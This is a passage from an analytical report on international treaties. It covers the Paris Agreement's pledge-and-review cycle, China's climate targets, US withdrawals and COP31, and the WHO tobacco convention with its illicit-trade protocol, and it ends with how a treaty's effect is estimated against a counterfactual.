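| 4.2 | Pursuing domestic measures aimed at the target | Yes, but each party chooses the measures |
| 4.2 | Achieving the target | No |
| 4.3 | Making each NDC stronger than the last | Disputed ("will") |
| 4.4 | Economy-wide cuts by developed countries | No ("should") |
| 13.7 | Reporting emissions and progress | Yes |
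| 14 | Reviewing collective progress every five years | Yes, for the parties as a group |

On the last day of the Paris talks, American lawyers noticed that the final draft of Article 4.4 had "shall" where they expected "should". "Shall" would have created a binding duty to cut emissions, which might have forced President Obama to seek the Senate's approval. The secretariat announced the change to "should" as a technical correction, and Obama later joined the agreement on his own authority.

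Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Lawyers disagree about how legally binding "will" is. The International Court of Justice held in its 2025 opinion that governments do not have complete discretion over their targets, but no body can reject an NDC for being too weak. In 2020 Brazil pledged the same percentage cut as before but measured it from a higher estimate of its 2005 emissions, which allowed it to emit more. It restored the original target level in 2023.

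Parties report on their emissions and progress every two years. Experts check the reports, and governments can question one another about them, though Article 13 requires the process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Every five years the parties carry out a global stocktake, which assesses their collective progress but not that of any one state. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030 and move away from fossil fuels. This stocktake was timed to end just over a year before the third round of NDCs was due, so that governments could take it into account. The next is in 2028, ahead of the NDCs due in 2030.

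A committee of twelve experts oversees compliance. Under rules that the parties agreed in 2018, it opens a case when a party fails to submit an NDC or a compulsory report, but it may not assess the quality of the contents. It can talk to the government concerned, help it seek finance, recommend a plan of action or publish a finding that the document is missing. It cannot impose a penalty like Kyoto's deduction from a country's next emissions allowance. This removes one reason for a state to leave the agreement, but it also means that a state risks little by staying and doing nothing.

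Parties have a mixed record on even the binding duties. By 18 November 2026, 167 of the 194 remaining parties had submitted new NDCs, according to a draft decision from Antalya, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Most had missed the original deadline of February 2025. Only 140 parties had filed the first of the new two-yearly reports, due at the end of 2024, though the poorest countries and small island states may file theirs when they choose.

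### China's three pledges

China, the largest emitter, has made a pledge in every round. The table follows Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) on its latest plan.

| | First pledge, 2015 | Update, 2021 | New pledge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2030 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide to peak "around 2030" | Peak "before 2030"; carbon neutrality before 2060 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak |
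| Carbon dioxide per unit of output, against 2005 | 60–65% lower | More than 65% lower | No new target |
| Non-fossil share of energy | About 20% | About 25% | 30% |
| Wind and solar capacity | No target | More than 1,200 gigawatts | 3,600 gigawatts |

The ratchet has worked on paper, since each of China's plans is stronger than the last and the 2025 plan is the first to include a pledge to cut total emissions. But a stronger target changes little if the country was going to meet it anyway, which is the problem of depth that Downs and his colleagues raised about treaties in general. Climate Action Tracker (2025), a research project that rates governments' climate policies, found that the 2021 targets were within the range of emissions it expected from China's existing policies.

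The same was true in 2025. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) projected that existing policies would put China's emissions in 2035 at 4–24% below their 2024 level, while the new pledge required a cut of 5–10%. The Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland projected a fall of 3–11% from the peak under current policies, compared with the promised 7–10%. China had also met its 2030 target for wind and solar power six years early. To reach the 2035 target, it needs to add about 200 gigawatts a year, and it added 360 in 2024.

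The 2025 pledge has no base year either, because China will measure the cut from whatever its peak turns out to be. If emissions rise by another 5% before they peak, a cut of 7% from the peak would leave them only about 2% below today's level.

China's target for carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of output, was more demanding. Emissions had grown quickly after the pandemic, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *China's New Climate Targets* argued that China could now meet its 2030 intensity target only by cutting its total emissions. The government then changed how it calculates intensity. CREA's *Beyond the headline targets* (2026), a study from an energy and air pollution research centre, found that intensity officially fell 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, but would have fallen 12.4% under the old definition. If China also uses the new definition to judge its Paris target,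 the target will be much easier to meet.

Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) links China's domestic plan for 2026–2030 to the 2035 pledge. The plan requires a further 17% cut in carbon intensity, but total emissions can still rise if the economy grows by more than about 3.8% a year. Coal policy has loosened. In 2021 the government planned for coal use to decline gradually during 2026–2030, but CREA found that the new coal plan aims only for a peak by 2030.

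The stocktake may have influenced what China's 2025 pledge covers. At Dubai the parties encouraged every country to set targets for all sectors and all greenhouse gases, and China did so for the first time in 2025. But China had already agreed to do this in a joint statement with the United States a month before the Dubai decision. The parties also asked for targets in line with 1.5°C of warming, which experts told Carbon Brief would require China to cut its emissions by at least 30% from their 2023 level.

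China's officials have a reason to set low targets. Wang Zhongying, who headed a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief that China treats its targets as a minimum it is certain to meet. A government that expects to be judged on whether it keeps its promises will tend to promise what it already plans to do. Pledge and review can therefore produce accurate reports of existing policy more easily than extra emissions cuts.

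### Projected warming since 2015

Two organisations regularly estimate how much warming the combined pledges and policies imply by 2100. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker uses a 50% chance. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable, and both organisations have revised their methods over time.

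| Year | UNEP, pledges | UNEP, current policies | Tracker, 2030 and 2035 targets | Tracker, current policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3–3.5°C | – | 2.7°C | 3.6°C |
| 2021 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C | 2.4°C | 2.7°C |
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

Nearly all of the improvement came before 2022. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that collective action has essentially stalled for five years because setbacks in some countries have cancelled out progress in others. The latest rise in its projection of warming under current policies, from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, comes mostly from updated data, not new government decisions.

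UNEP's series is harder to interpret. Its projections fell by about 0.3°C in 2025, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of this to a change of method and estimates that the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. The Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the projection with pledges went back up in the next set of figures. The loss of the American pledge probably explains part of the increase.

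The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. The draft decision at Antalya credited the parties with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C before Paris to around 2.6°C. The 4°C figure comes from "some projections", and both organisations in the table had lower estimates in 2015. The improvement is 0.9°C when measured from Climate Action Tracker's estimate of 3.6°C for policies at the time.

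Global emissions have not yet started to fall. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. Over the previous decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. But growth slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

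If governments carry out their new NDCs in full, UNEP expects emissions in 2035 to be 11–15% below their 2025 level. A path that keeps warming below 2°C requires a 24% cut by then. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path requires a 45% cut, of which the pledges would deliver between a quarter and a third. On that path, warming would still peak at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100, which would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

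UNEP changed this benchmark in 2026 because it no longer considered it possible to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The shortfall in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year against the new path, but would have been 25 billion against the old one. A reader comparing the headline gaps in the two reports could mistake the effect of the easier benchmark for progress.

The ratchet therefore worked between 2015 and 2021, at least in the sense that both pledges and policies improved. The 2025 round of pledges, the first to follow a global stocktake, brought little further improvement. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said much the same when the plans came in (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*).

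### Paris, cheap solar power and national politics

Other causes could explain much of the earlier improvement. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 80% in the six years before Paris, helped by German subsidies and state-supported Chinese manufacturers. Since then, according to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Some of the demand came from governments meeting their NDCs, so Paris may have helped prices fall further. But governments would have had good reason to buy cheaper electricity even without a treaty obligation.

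American climate policy changed direction twice while the country was a party to the Paris Agreement. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $369 billion for clean energy and other climate measures. Harvard EELP, a law programme that tracks environmental policy, cites projections that the act would help cut emissions to about 40% below their 2005 level by 2030, instead of 30%. In July 2025 a new Congress ended or restricted many of the act's tax credits. The United States was still bound by the agreement, but control of Congress and the presidency had passed to the other political party.

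There is stronger evidence that the Paris Agreement influenced long-term targets. Article 4.1 calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, now usually called net zero. Almost no country had such a goal in 2015, but by 2024 countries responsible for more than 80% of world emissions had announced one. The connection is easy to trace in Britain. At Paris, governments asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5°C of warming. When it appeared in 2018, British ministers asked their official advisers whether the country's target was still adequate, and in 2019 Parliament raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero.

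The case for the agreement rests heavily on governments' long-term targets. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.6°C of warming from the 2030 and 2035 targets alone, but 2.1°C if governments also meet their long-term ones. In Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, Bill Hare, whose institute helps run the tracker, said that Paris had steered national policy and public expectations, and that a peak in world emissions before 2030 was in sight. Under the agreement, China and India also accepted the same cycle of pledges and reports as Europe, which Kyoto's negotiators had never achieved. After Copenhagen, a treaty with stricter limits for all the large emitters was not a realistic alternative.

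A net-zero target for 2050 or 2060 is easy for politicians to announce. Near-term targets are a harder test, and the largest emitter's near-term target is roughly what it expected to achieve anyway. Pledge and review also gives governments no way to make their efforts conditional on each other's, so a country that raises its target gets nothing from the others in return. Barrett's objection to Kyoto, that it gave states too little incentive to cut emissions, applies to Paris at least as strongly. UNEP estimates that each five-year pledging cycle with emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

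The long-term targets and the regular reports would probably be quite different without the Paris Agreement. There is much less evidence that the agreement has made governments cut emissions faster in the near term, and the record of the five years since 2021 suggests it has not. Critics make the stronger claim that governments would have done more without it, but this is also hard to support, because the main obstacles since then have been domestic politics and energy demand.

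### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and is now leaving the convention as well.

| Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took or takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 (rejoined 19 February 2021) |
| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

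President Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017, but Article 28 does not allow a party to give notice during its first three years. The exit did not take effect until the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, and Joe Biden reversed it within months. By 2025 the three years had passed, so the second withdrawal took only the one-year notice period quoted in the United Nations notification.

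The United States strengthened its pledge as the agreement intended. Its first pledge was to cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and its second, in 2021, was to cut them by 50–52% by 2030. It then left the agreement without penalty. A rule that each pledge must exceed the last has little effect on a government that can leave.

Leaving the convention makes it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, because a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a president could rely on that approval or would need a new vote.

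The American withdrawal has done limited damage so far. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. When Trump announced the withdrawal from the convention in January 2026, no other country had ever said it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. But governments can weaken their policies without leaving. Climate Action Tracker reports that Canada and New Zealand, both still parties, are rolling back climate action, as is the United States.

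### Antalya

COP31 gave the parties a chance to repair one weakness in the cycle. Since 2016 they have had a mandate to consider further guidance on the "features" of NDCs. A rule requiring every target to have a base year, for example, would have removed the main ambiguity in China's 2035 pledge. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* that the EU, the United Kingdom, several other developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted NDCs that others could measure and compare.

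China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, replied that the agreement already contained enough guidance and that comparing NDCs would be "intrusive". The African and Arab Groups also opposed new features. Egypt pointed out that nobody had defined an NDC in line with 1.5°C, and argued that a definition would first require agreement on each country's fair share. This is a serious objection, since a global emissions path does not determine how much any one country should cut, but it does not explain why a country could not state the year from which it measures its own target. The parties reached no agreement, and the item goes automatically to the next session.

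The main political text, the proposed "Antalya pact", also failed. The EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels. The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran until the 22nd, making it the longest COP in history, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

The EU argued that accepting the text would undo earlier progress. The parties had agreed at Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, and the EU wanted later decisions to build on that. The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026) quotes the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, calling the result "a step backwards on science and ambition". Vanuatu, a small island state much poorer than the EU, also found the text's omission of fossil fuels unacceptable, according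 to Reuters' *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal* (2026).

Many developing countries blamed the EU. Chatterjee and Kung report that its negotiators threatened to walk out unless the text explicitly mentioned the need to move away from fossil fuels. According to their sources, the EU and some allies had also told the organisers the night before that they would reject any outcome without a "roadmap" for that transition. Brazil had launched the roadmap as a voluntary initiative when it presided over the previous COP, and the parties had never adopted it. Opponents therefore thought the EU was trying to put a voluntary project into a formal decision. They also complained that the Turkish and Australian organisers had released no new texts for two days and stopped consulting several groups. One negotiator accused developed countries of hypocrisy for making new fossil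 fuel deals during the conference.

The two sides also disagree about who was in the minority. Chatterjee and Kung's unnamed sources say that the EU claimed the support of 130 countries for the roadmap, while groups with more than 100 members opposed it. There are fewer than 200 parties, so the numbers cannot both be right. Some small island states and least developed countries appear on both sides, and there was no vote to settle the count. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group blocking any mention of fossil fuels and a majority refusing a text without one. Both accounts say the final text collapsed when the EU and its allies refused it, but they differ on whether the EU was defending an existing commitment or demanding a new one.

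The failure did not cancel anyone's NDC. Murat Kurum, the conference president, said that governments would carry out existing decisions, and the parties adopted several lesser decisions. About 80 countries also signed a separate pledge to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35% by 2035. The collapse has increased calls to reform the consensus rule, but the parties could not agree on that either. They postponed the guidance on NDCs and their discussion of how the climate talks take decisions to the next COP.

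## The tobacco convention and its protocol on illicit trade

The parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) have also postponed disputes they could not settle by consensus, most recently in November 2025. But the FCTC was a much stronger treaty than the climate convention from the start. Governments adopted it on 21 May 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005. Its parties, which now number 183, have added only one protocol in more than twenty years.

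### Specific duties in the convention itself

Unlike the climate convention, the tobacco convention lists the measures it expects from each party. The table follows the text that the WHO publishes.

| Subject | What each party has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings (Article 11) | Put rotating warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of the pack, and preferably 50% or more; stop misleading terms such as "light" | Three years |
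| Advertising (Article 13) | Ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict them if its constitution rules out a ban | Five years |
| Smoke-free places (Article 8) | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | None |
| Sales to minors (Article 16) | Prohibit them | None |
| Taxes (Article 6) | Take health goals into account ("should"); raise taxes if it chooses ("may") | None |

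The deadlines run from when the convention took effect for each party, so the first parties had until February 2008 for warnings and February 2010 for advertising. The convention does not allow reservations, which are statements exempting a state from part of a treaty. As a last resort, a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment or a protocol, whereas the climate convention does not provide for a vote on protocols.

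The convention's wording is weakest on taxes. Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, found that price and tax increases were among the most effective ways to reduce smoking. Article 6 also describes such measures as effective, but it firmly requires governments only to report tax rates and consumption trends to the COP. It protects each government's right to set its own tax policy, since few finance ministries would have let health officials negotiate their tax rates.

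### The negotiations

The WHO had held the power to make treaties under its constitution since 1948 but had never used it. In May 1995 its member states asked whether guidelines, a declaration or a convention on tobacco would be feasible. Two lawyers, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, recommended a framework convention, a design they took from environmental law, because it would let governments agree on a general aim before settling the disputed details. The member states endorsed the idea in 1996. The project gained momentum in 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister who had chaired a UN commission on environment and development, became the WHO's director-general. Negotiations opened in October 2000.

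The United States, Germany and Japan all had large cigarette industries, and Japan's government owned most of Japan Tobacco. These three countries resisted a complete ban on tobacco advertising. African states, which negotiated as a bloc, pressed for the ban together with India, Thailand and the Pacific islands. They won it in the final session, with an exception for countries whose constitutions rule it out. Developing countries had mostly sought exemptions for themselves in the climate talks, but they wanted strict rules on tobacco because cigarette companies were expanding into their markets.

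The United States opposed the ban on reservations until shortly before the vote, then joined the consensus and signed in May 2004. President George W. Bush never sent the convention to the Senate, and no later president has done so. Because treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, senators from tobacco-growing states have considerable influence, and without reservations the Senate could not exempt the country from articles it disliked. American law also fell short of the convention, since cigarette packs carried only small text warnings on the side. In 2009 Congress ordered pictorial warnings on half of the front and back, but lawsuits delayed them for more than a decade. The American absence matters less for the tobacco convention than for the climate convention, because smoking in the United States does little harm to people in other countries.

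### Guidelines instead of protocols

The drafters expected further protocols, and under Article 13 the parties are to consider one on cross-border advertising. Instead, the parties have mostly used guidelines, which the COP can adopt without any parliament's approval. Under Article 7, the COP must propose guidelines for the main measures to reduce demand.

These guidelines go well beyond the treaty's minimum. The convention requires warnings on 30% of the pack, but the 2008 guidelines recommend more than 50%. Article 8 calls for "protection" from smoke, which the 2007 guidelines interpret as completely smoke-free indoor spaces, without separate smoking rooms, within five years. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), the partial guidelines on product contents urge parties to prohibit or restrict ingredients that make tobacco more palatable, a subject on which the treaty gives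 no detail.

The guidelines do not bind parties the way the convention's articles do. But Bettcher points out in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that the parties agree on the guidelines. Under the general law of treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means. Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines count as such agreements.

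Plain packaging was the main test of this question. The 2008 guidelines recommend that parties consider removing logos, colours and brand images from packs. Australia required this from December 2012, leaving the brand name in a standard typeface on a drab brown background with large warnings. Cigarette companies sued in Australia's High Court and lost. Philip Morris also brought a claim under an investment treaty. A tribunal dismissed it in 2015 because the company had restructured its business to sue, so the tribunal did not decide whether the law was justified.

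Several tobacco-exporting countries challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, arguing that it restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably interfered with trademarks. Australia replied that the guidelines were an international standard, so its law should be presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2018 the WTO panel rejected that argument but upheld the law, finding that it helped to reduce smoking. The panel also cited the guidelines as evidence of accepted health policy when it found the interference with trademarks justified. The WTO's appeal body confirmed the result in 2020.

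Such evidence can be more valuable to a poorer country. Uruguay required warnings on 80% of the pack and allowed only one version of each brand. Philip Morris challenged these rules, and the tribunal ruled for Uruguay in 2016. It reasoned that a country with limited resources could rely on the convention's shared research instead of commissioning its own. By 2025 about 25 countries had adopted plain packaging. The guidelines gave other governments a model and some protection against lawsuits, though Australia's law might have survived without them.

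### Article 5.3 and the tobacco industry

Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The climate convention has no equivalent for oil companies. The article does not define this protection, so most of the practical detail comes from guidelines the COP adopted in 2008. These advise officials to meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to make those meetings transparent, and to refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry.

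Few governments follow this advice fully. In 2018 Chung-Hall and colleagues reported that no country had met the recommended standard and that industry interference was still the largest barrier to carrying out the convention. According to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), 44% of reporting parties had measures to limit unnecessary contact between officials and the industry.

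### Which measures governments have adopted

The secretariat received reports from 129 of the 183 parties in 2025, and 90% of those parties had comprehensive tobacco laws. The WHO's 2025 report on the tobacco epidemic, which also covers countries outside the convention, lists 110 countries with large pictorial warnings, 79 with complete smoke-free laws and 68 with complete advertising bans. Since 2022, only three countries had raised taxes to the WHO's recommended level of at least 75% of the retail price.

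Chung-Hall and colleagues concluded that progress had been faster on articles with guidelines and deadlines. Warnings fit this pattern, but advertising bans have spread more slowly despite a treaty deadline, and Article 5.3 is also an exception, having had guidelines since 2008. The constitutional exception explains only part of the shortfall on advertising, since only 26 of the 129 reporting parties said they needed it. Opposition probably matters as much as the legal design, since an advertising ban also affects broadcasters, shops and sports clubs. How far the convention caused these laws and the decline in smoking is a separate question.

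Article 2.1 also encourages governments to go further than the treaty requires, and a group of experts has compiled a list of stricter measures. The WHO FCTC's *First report of Committee A* (2025) describes these as voluntary options, and in November 2025 the COP invited parties to "note" them. Earlier that month, the Maldives had gone beyond the treaty by banning tobacco for anyone born from 2007 onwards. This kind of tightening comes from individual governments, and the COP mainly publicises it.

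### The protocol on illicit trade

The parties negotiated a protocol on only one subject, smuggling. Cheap illegal cigarettes undermine tobacco taxes, and no country can stop a cross-border trade alone. In the 1990s large quantities of genuine cigarettes left factories as exports and reappeared untaxed on other markets. The European Community sued American manufacturers, accusing them of complicity. The parties adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products in Seoul in November 2012. It needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, and did so in September 2018, almost six years later.

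The protocol is meant to control every stage between the factory and the shop. The European Commission (2013) summarised the main duties before the EU joined. Anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or cigarette machinery needs a licence or equivalent approval. Companies must also check their customers (due diligence), so that a manufacturer cannot plausibly claim ignorance when it ships a small country far more cigarettes than people there could smoke.

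Tracking and tracing is the most ambitious part of the protocol. Each pack carries a unique code, and companies record where it was made, where it was meant to be sold and who handled it on the way. A customs officer who finds the pack in the wrong country can scan the code and see where it left the legal route. If another country issued the code, the officer can request the record through a central information point at the convention's secretariat. Parties had five years to mark cigarettes and have ten years for other tobacco products. They must also criminalise serious smuggling, destroy what they seize and help each other with investigations and prosecutions. Under the protocol, they should consider charging companies for the tax lost on seized goods.

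In 2025, 69 parties to the protocol were due to report, compared with 183 for the convention. Of the 69, 46 reported, and the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) records what they had done to implement the protocol.

| Measure | Share of the 46 reporting parties |
|---|---|
| Licence for importing cigarettes | 89% |
| Licence for making cigarettes | 80% |
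| Markings on cigarette packs | 70% |
| Power to charge for tax lost on seized goods | 59% |
| Compulsory due diligence | 44% |
| Sharing enforcement information with other countries | 41% |
| Joint work on criminal investigations | 33% |
| Legal assistance in another country's case | 22% |

The 70% that mark packs are about 32 countries, fewer than half of the protocol's parties. Parties do best on measures they can carry out alone and worst on cooperation, which was the main reason for having a treaty. Some parties may have had no case to cooperate on.

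### Why so few countries have joined

A health ministry can lead on warnings and smoking bans, but the protocol also requires work from customs, tax authorities, police and prosecutors. Parties told the secretariat that they lacked money, equipment and suitable laws. Ecuador, Gabon and Kenya were among those that reported industry interference. The same obstacles probably deter other countries from joining. At their 2024 meeting in Panama, the parties warned of industry efforts to sabotage the protocol and urged all members of the convention to join, according to GATC's *Ensuring momentum on implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025), a briefing from an alliance of campaign groups.

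The incentives are also weaker. A country that bans smoking in offices benefits even if its neighbours do not, but much of the value of a tracing system depends on other countries having one. China, which makes more than a third of the world's cigarettes, signed the protocol in 2013 but had not ratified it by 2025. The United States cannot join while it stays outside the convention.

The central information point shows how slowly the protocol's shared parts have developed. The secretariat launched it in September 2023, when the five-year deadline passed. It was an interim system in which officials exchange requests manually by encrypted message. In July 2025 parties were still naming the officials who would run it in each country, and the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global information-sharing focal point (Article 8 of the Protocol)* (2025) contained no data on its use.

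The protocol's parties met in Geneva from 24 to 26 November 2025. They adopted decisions on licensing, on sharing information about seizures and on cooperation in criminal investigations. They also set up a working group to study whether governments could control the main materials that illegal factories need. The protocol had called for research on this in 2023, five years after it entered into force. The parties' new budget allots $200,000 to help at least 20 countries build tracing systems. That is about $10,000 each, which could pay for advice but not for a national system.

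### Who should run the tracing systems

The protocol bars governments from delegating their tracing duties to the tobacco industry. Some contact between the two is unavoidable, because companies have to print the codes during high-speed production and governments may make them pay for the system. The dispute is over who controls the codes and the data.

Philip Morris International developed a coding system called Codentify and licensed it free to its three main competitors in 2010. Campaigners objected that a company suspected of supplying smugglers should not run the system meant to catch it. In 2016 the companies transferred Codentify to a technology firm, Inexto, which said it was independent. In 2018 researchers at the University of Bath argued that Inexto and similar firms still served the industry's interests.

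In the EU's system, which has operated since 2019, governments appoint the bodies that issue the codes, while manufacturers choose and pay the firms that store the data, subject to the European Commission's approval. Critics think this gives companies too much control. The Commission relies on independence rules and outside audits. The public evidence does not show that companies have manipulated the EU's data, but manipulation would be easier under this arrangement than if governments chose the storage firms.

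### The EU auditors' findings

The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) shows how much the protocol's effect depends on national administration, even among well-resourced members. The EU and 19 of its 27 member states are parties to the protocol. The auditors visited Belgium, Spain, Poland and Romania and surveyed the other member states.

Officials had cooperated with another member state in only 14 of the 40 seizures examined, ten from each of the four countries. Some of the other 26 may have had no foreign connection. In Belgium and Romania the health ministry was responsible for the protocol, although most of the work falls to customs. The European Commission has no formal role in monitoring how member states carry out the protocol, and the group it set up to discuss the subject last met in January 2019.

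The auditors also found that about half of the member states had voluntary agreements with tobacco companies, generally unpublished. In the four countries they visited, even the customs authorities did not know what the agreements contained, though officials valued the companies' help in identifying counterfeit cigarettes and machinery. The agreements are non-binding, and the Article 5.3 guidelines advise governments to refuse agreements of that kind. Because of the secrecy, the auditors could not judge whether the agreements complied. The EU also has binding agreements with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco that run until 2030, but nobody has assessed their effect.

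Illegal products made up an estimated 8.8% of cigarettes smoked in the EU in 2023, costing €13 billion a year in lost revenue. The auditors warn that no reliable estimate exists, and many governments depend on industry-funded studies. Without a good baseline, nobody can tell whether the protocol has reduced smuggling.

The trade has also changed since the parties wrote the protocol. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks*, quotes the lead auditor, Petri Sarvamaa, saying that illegal factories are "mushrooming" across the EU. Tracing can reveal where a genuine pack left the legal route, but illegal factories do not register their packs. A missing or false code helps an officer recognise a counterfeit but does not show where it came from. Controlling machinery and raw materials therefore matters more, and EU rules on both are still incomplete.

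### E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches

New nicotine products test whether the convention can adapt to a market its drafters did not foresee. The convention defines tobacco products as those made wholly or partly from tobacco leaf. This definition covers heated tobacco, in which a device warms the leaf without burning it, but does not clearly cover e-cigarettes, which vaporise a liquid, or pouches of nicotine powder that users place under the lip. But Article 5.2 requires policies to reduce "nicotine addiction", which gives supporters of strict rules a basis for including these products. Opponents can cite Article 1, which includes "harm reduction" in its definition of tobacco control.

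In the secretariat's 2025 survey, 91 parties said that nicotine e-cigarettes were legally on sale and 70 said the same of pouches, but only 40 reported testing what e-cigarettes contain. Several governments have extended their advertising bans to the new products, but New Zealand halved its tax on heated tobacco and Sweden cut its tax on snus, a traditional oral tobacco.

At the COP in Geneva in November 2025, Brazil proposed encouraging parties to take further measures against nicotine addiction. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text that campaigners considered close to the industry's position. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that the parties debated for many hours without reaching consensus and postponed the question to their 2027 meeting in Yerevan. They did call for a ban on using or selling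 these products on UN premises. A few days later, the protocol's parties discussed illegal e-cigarettes but only noted a report on them.

Campaigners blame industry influence, and one told Sassmannshausen that the membership of some delegations was "a bit out of control". But governments also disagree about health policy. A Cochrane review of clinical trials found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people stop smoking than patches or gum. Strict rules could therefore keep some adults smoking, while loose rules could addict teenagers who would never have smoked. The earlier guidelines dealt with cigarettes, on which the evidence was settled and health ministries largely agreed.

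The parties could amend the convention's definition by a three-quarters vote. The amendment would take effect only after 122 parties, two-thirds of the current total, had accepted it, and would apply only to those that accepted it. Meanwhile, governments have made their own rules, and the WHO counted 133 countries that regulated or banned e-cigarettes in 2024, up from 122 in 2022.

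## How a treaty's effect is told apart from the existing trend

When governments adopted the tobacco convention in 2003, world cigarette consumption per adult had already been falling since about 1985, according to *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019). Some of the decline after 2003 would therefore have happened anyway, and only the rest can be attributed to the convention. A treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

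A treaty's effect is different from compliance with it and from reaching its goal. As Downs and his colleagues argued, a country can comply fully with a treaty that changes little; it can also breach one that changes a great deal. Suppose a treaty requires a country to cut its emissions from 100 units to 95, while scientists think only a cut to 50 would solve the problem. If emissions fall to 97 but would otherwise have risen to 130, the country is in breach and far from the goal, yet the treaty has prevented 33 units. All 36 countries that took part throughout Kyoto's first period complied, but that doesn't show how many tonnes of emissions the protocol prevented.

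### Willing members and affected outsiders

One way to estimate what would have happened without a treaty is to look at countries that stayed out. But the states that ratify first are usually those that already want to act, which biases the comparison (selection bias). If members' emissions would have fallen by 10% without the treaty and they fall by 12% with it, while outsiders' emissions stay level, a simple comparison puts the treaty's effect at 12 percentage points when it is actually 2.

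Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments mostly kept a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain currency payments. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that the promise had mainly attracted governments that would have behaved that way anyway. A reply to von Stein, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that selection bias is a problem but argues that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. So even if many members were already willing to comply, the treaty may still have changed their conduct.

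The other main obstacle is that treaties influence states that never join. Suppose a treaty leads members to cut emissions by 10 units and outsiders to cut theirs by 4. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 6, although the true total is 14. If factories move abroad instead and outsiders' emissions rise by 4, the comparison gives 14, although the true total is 6. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, point out that a full estimate would require a "twin Earth" on which the treaty did not exist.

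A treaty's effect is also hard to date, because governments and companies may act before the treaty binds them, as some CFC producers did. Isaksen (2018) argues that earlier studies of the acid rain protocols, including ones that credited the 1988 protocol with cutting nitrogen oxides, did not deal adequately with any of these problems.

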